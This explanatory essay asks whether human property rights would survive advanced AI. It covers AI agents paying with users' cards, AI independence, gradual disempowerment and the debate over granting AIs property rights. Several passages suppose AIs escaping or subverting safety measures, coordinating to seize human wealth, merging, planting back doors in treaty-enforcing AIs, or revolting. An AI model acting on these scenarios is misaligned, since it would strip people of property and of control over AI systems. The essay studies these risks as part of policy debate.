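Letting an AI agent make purchases does not give it money of its own. OpenAI's payment system for Dots, described in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), lets an agent pay with the user's card without seeing the card details. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user still reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Some retailers ban AI agents altogether. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so approval may not always be required for each purchase, but an agent buying without it would still be spending someone else's money.

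Millidge's premise therefore looks wrong about long tasks but much stronger about independence. A company gains from an AI that can work unattended for a year, but not from letting that AI keep the proceeds. Davidson likewise sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital. He thinks they are more likely to come to own it as a side effect, if people start to empathise with the AIs they use.

An AI could also become independent without any change in the law. One commenter on the wider debate pointed out that an AI could work through a person willing to lend it a bank account and a legal identity, or could manage assets for a human owner content to leave it alone. A ban on AI property would not cover the second case, since the owner is human, but a rule requiring people to take part in important decisions might.

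Others would openly let AIs own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two ways of dealing with unaligned AIs that ask for autonomy. One, which researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris work on, is to stop them from escaping or subverting safety measures. The essay's alternative is to grant them autonomy and, eventually, many of the rights that adult humans have, including ownership of themselves and the right to make contracts, so they could legally keep what they earned.

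## Whether human property rights would still be enforced

Laws that forbid or allow AIs to own property protect people only while somebody enforces them. Millidge mostly takes enforcement for granted. In his 2024 post, he briefly discusses conflict, saying that AIs may coordinate much more easily than humans and that humanity might not win a war against them. Otherwise he assumes peace, and in a later version of the post he also assumes that capitalism and the rule of law survive.

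One reader of the LessWrong version asked why anyone should worry about how humans would fare under capitalism when very powerful AIs could abolish it, or rebuild it without human property rights, if they disliked the results. In Millidge's argument, the courts uphold every claim that owners have, whereas the reader worried that they would stop doing so.

### One AI or many

Millidge addressed part of this question in a January 2026 blog post on whether one AI or many will dominate. He thinks wealth and ownership would mean nothing under a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to control everything that matters, because people would keep property only at its whim. On this view, anyone who discusses capital after AGI is assuming a world of many independent agents, mostly AIs, that trade peacefully under human governments and human law.

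He leans weakly towards expecting such a world. To leave the rest behind, one AI would have to double its capabilities in much less time than its lead over the closest rival. He says training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so an AI with a six-month lead could complete only one or two rounds of improvement in that time. The other AIs could also ally against the leader, which might be stronger than any one of them but weaker than all of them together. He is less sure about the long run. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he suggested that AIs might merge into ever larger minds until only one remained, and that this would be irreversible.

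Human property can't mean much without many AIs, but their number alone doesn't explain why they would go on respecting it.

### What states need from people

A share certificate has value only because a court will order the company to hand over the dividends and officials will use force if the company refuses. Owners therefore depend on a state that is willing and able to enforce their claims.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their citizens largely because they depended on them for taxes, labor and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow him. A government can more easily ignore its citizens when it needs them less. The paper's example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and uses some of that income to keep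 the elite and the army loyal.

AI could replace people in all of these roles. Taxes would come from AI-run companies, AIs would do the work, and automated police and weapons would do the fighting. The same systems could predict and stop an uprising, which has been people's last resort against a bad government. AIs might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand, so an owner could lose a company in court without knowing why.

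Owning the companies that would pay the taxes may not make shareholders safer than workers. The government needs the companies' output, which could continue after it cancelled the shares if AIs did the work, ran the firms and chose their investments. Workers whose labour is needed can strike, but shareholders can only refuse to invest again, which matters little to a government with other sources of money.

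Millidge expects human political power to outlast economic power partly because welfare states have been growing. Kulveit and colleagues think welfare payments could weaken people further, because citizens who live on state support no longer fund the state, and the state gains power over them. If they are right, people might keep their political power for a while, but only out of habit and because the old laws still stood.

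The rentier states are better evidence that people would lose political influence than that their property would be confiscated. Their rulers still have to pay for the loyalty of human soldiers and powerful families. A government with an AI army would not have to, so it could confiscate more than these rulers have, but no such government has existed yet.

Another LessWrong commenter was more hopeful. The commenter expected the most dangerous AIs to come from the military and police, who have to plan against opponents, but noted that these institutions exist mainly to maintain the current system. Such AIs would protect owners if they were loyal to the law, but AIs loyal to their commander would do so only as long as the commander wanted.

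### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

This question became prominent when Trammell and Patel predicted that the richest families would end up owning nearly everything. One of the conditions of their prediction is that AI helps to "lock in a more stable world". In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises but objects to the premises, including an unstated one that private property will be respected forever and on any scale, even when people own galaxies.

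He quotes several people who share this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that property has not historically been robust to changes this large. Jan Kulveit described faith in property as a second stage of denial, in which people who first told themselves that their labour would always be valuable tell themselves the same about their AI shares.

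In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson found it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities still being under human control and governed by the property laws of 2025. He thought uncontrollable AI was more realistic. He also expected people's own understanding of property to change considerably if AI did bring abundance.

These objections have different consequences for humanity. Yudkowsky has in mind AIs that don't care about human law and could take everything. Thompson's second doubt requires only that people change their minds. Mowshowitz notes that Trammell and Patel themselves propose heavy taxes on wealth, which he calls the nice way of not respecting private property. If a government taxes human billionaires and gives the money to other humans, the human share of wealth stays the same.

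### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi has made the most developed opposing case. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He argues in *The case for AI property rights* that secure property rights solve a coordination problem, and that AIs that violated humans' property rights would endanger themselves.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

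Guive Assadi points to War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–21, under which the state seized industry without compensation and took crops from peasants. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he says that as a result industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. World War I and the Russian Civil War caused some of this damage, and the figures don't separate their effects from those of the policy.

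Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can. They would then have something to lose if property became insecure. They wouldn't need to like humans to respect property. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them, and might expect more paperclips that way than from a risky revolt. AIs wouldn't need human instincts either. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers have little private property, and that they ridicule, shun or sometimes kill a skilled hunter who won't share. He concludes that large societies protect property because it is useful to them.

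Filan's main objection is that property rights are useful because owners do useful things. Alaskans work, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. AIs could seize the property of humans, who would produce nothing, without taking it from anyone still productive.

Assadi replied that most AIs will expect to become unproductive too. A model that has work today will lose it when a better one appears and will then live off its savings, as humans will, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob those who no longer work. The very best AIs might never expect to be replaced, but they would still employ and trade with the rest, who might demand higher pay, go on strike, or wreck their own data centres to leave nothing worth stealing. Filan pointed out that the best AIs would have a temptation human conquerors never had, because they could run copies of themselves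 on the computers they seized.

AIs' incentive to seize human property also depends on how much humans own. If humans hold 2% of all wealth, seizing it makes the AIs about 2% richer. If the resulting fear cuts economic growth from 30% a year to 29%, the AIs are worse off within three years than if they had left humans alone. If humans hold half of all wealth, seizing it doubles what the AIs have, and the same slowdown takes about 90 years to cancel the gain. So the dilution Millidge predicts would also make human wealth less worth stealing. But the AIs end up worse off only if the seizure slows growth, and Filan doubts that it would.

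### The conditions

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI rapidly overtakes everyone else, since that AI would have nobody to coordinate with and no use for the existing economy. He gives a 5–10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software at an accelerating rate.

His argument also depends on AIs joining the economy gradually. He expects them to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, so that they work alongside humans under human law and are still using that law when human labour becomes obsolete. He says the smartest AIs still struggled at the start of 2026 with tasks such as online shopping and booking flights. Rapid progress on such tasks could shorten the period in which AIs and humans work together. But an agent that shops with its user's card, as OpenAI's Dots do, is joining the economy under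 human rules, much as he hoped.

Tasmania is Assadi's example of what happens without this shared history. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a colonial war and removed the few survivors to a penal colony. Assadi considers this the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. He attributes this to the enormous gap in capability and to the two peoples never having shared a property system. He expects the gap between AIs and humans to become as large eventually, but only after they have shared a property system for a long time.

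To show that a gap alone need not be fatal, he compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The seller doesn't understand Amazon's legal structures or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. The comparison assumes much of what it is meant to prove, because police and courts protect the seller, and people like him elect the government that runs those institutions.

The last condition is that AIs still find it hard to coordinate, because AIs that could act as one would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi thinks coordination will remain hard even for perfectly rational AIs, because they will have private information that they can't credibly reveal and will struggle to bind themselves to future promises. He argues that sharing source code won't solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AIs could jointly build a third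 to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

Millidge is much less confident that coordination will stay hard. In his San Diego talk, he said that AIs could send each other their internal states directly, remember every past betrayal and read one another's thoughts, which might make deception essentially impossible. They could even merge, leaving no separate parties to make a treaty. He presented this as speculation, and people still can't read a neural network reliably. But Assadi's argument holds only if coordination stays difficult for as long as humans own anything, so a single lasting breakthrough in coordination between AIs could undermine it.

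Millidge also said that cooperation depends on agents having roughly equal power, because one that is far stronger than the rest can do as it likes. A large population of AIs might be roughly equal to one another but far more powerful than humans. They could then have honest courts and secure property among themselves without extending either to people. Millidge hopes that most AIs will be aligned and will band together against the few that are not. Human property would then be safe because the AIs protecting it cared about people, and Assadi's argument would be a backup.

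### Seizing property from one group

Assadi's argument also requires AIs to see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. Mowshowitz doubts they would. He expects that if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough, AIs will at some point coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless, though he gives no examples.

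Assadi discusses a case that fits fairly well. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, and under a policy associated with Thomas Jefferson they took up modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration stripped them of their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the Indian Wars became worse. Those are real harms, but he doesn't claim that white Americans began to fear for their own farms, and his argument about AIs depends on that kind of fear.

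Assadi summarises the danger to AIs with Martin Niemöller's poem about failing to speak up when the Nazis came for other people. As Assadi says, Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, and he became a dissident only when the regime turned on members of his own congregation. He learned the lesson too late to help the first victims. AIs might see the danger sooner, as Assadi expects, but they might also judge correctly that they were not next.

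Conquerors have usually not taken everything. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. But he also says the Spanish allowed this because it made Mexico easier to run, and AIs may not need human help to run anything. Partial seizure can also be severe. In the interview with Filan, Assadi described Jefferson's plan as a semi-coerced sale that might have left tribes with about a tenth of their land. He considered the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just.

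Filan raised the possibility that each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, but that once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs each independently had that chance, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would do it. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and replied that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land.

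### What AI property rights would cost

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also propose giving AIs economic rights, but Assadi says they assume AIs will want to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. His own proposal is meant to work even when humans have nothing to sell. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who should care more about whether its inhabitants obey the law than whether they share the retirees' values. Hanson therefore treats alignment as less important, whereas Assadi thinks property rights would encourage it, because a company could recover its training costs only from an AI that wanted to pay them back.

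Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could probably train it to do anything else, and would hardly need the protection of property rights. Assadi agreed that property rights would be much less useful if alignment were guaranteed forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but thinks later ones' values will drift, and he wants the property system in place by then. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't.

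This protection conflicts with Millidge's remedy. If humanity bars AIs from independence, they can't build up wealth, but they also have no stake in the law that protects human wealth, and Assadi fears they would have a reason to revolt. Letting AIs own property would give them that stake, but it would also allow Millidge's mechanisms to start working. Assadi accepts much of this. He thinks AIs will come to control most property whatever people do, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings, and he wants people to keep what they have.

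As a compromise, Millidge suggests that the company that builds an AI could keep a share of the AI's earnings. A larger share would slow the decline of humanity's part of the economy, but it would also leave the AI with less to lose if property rights collapsed.
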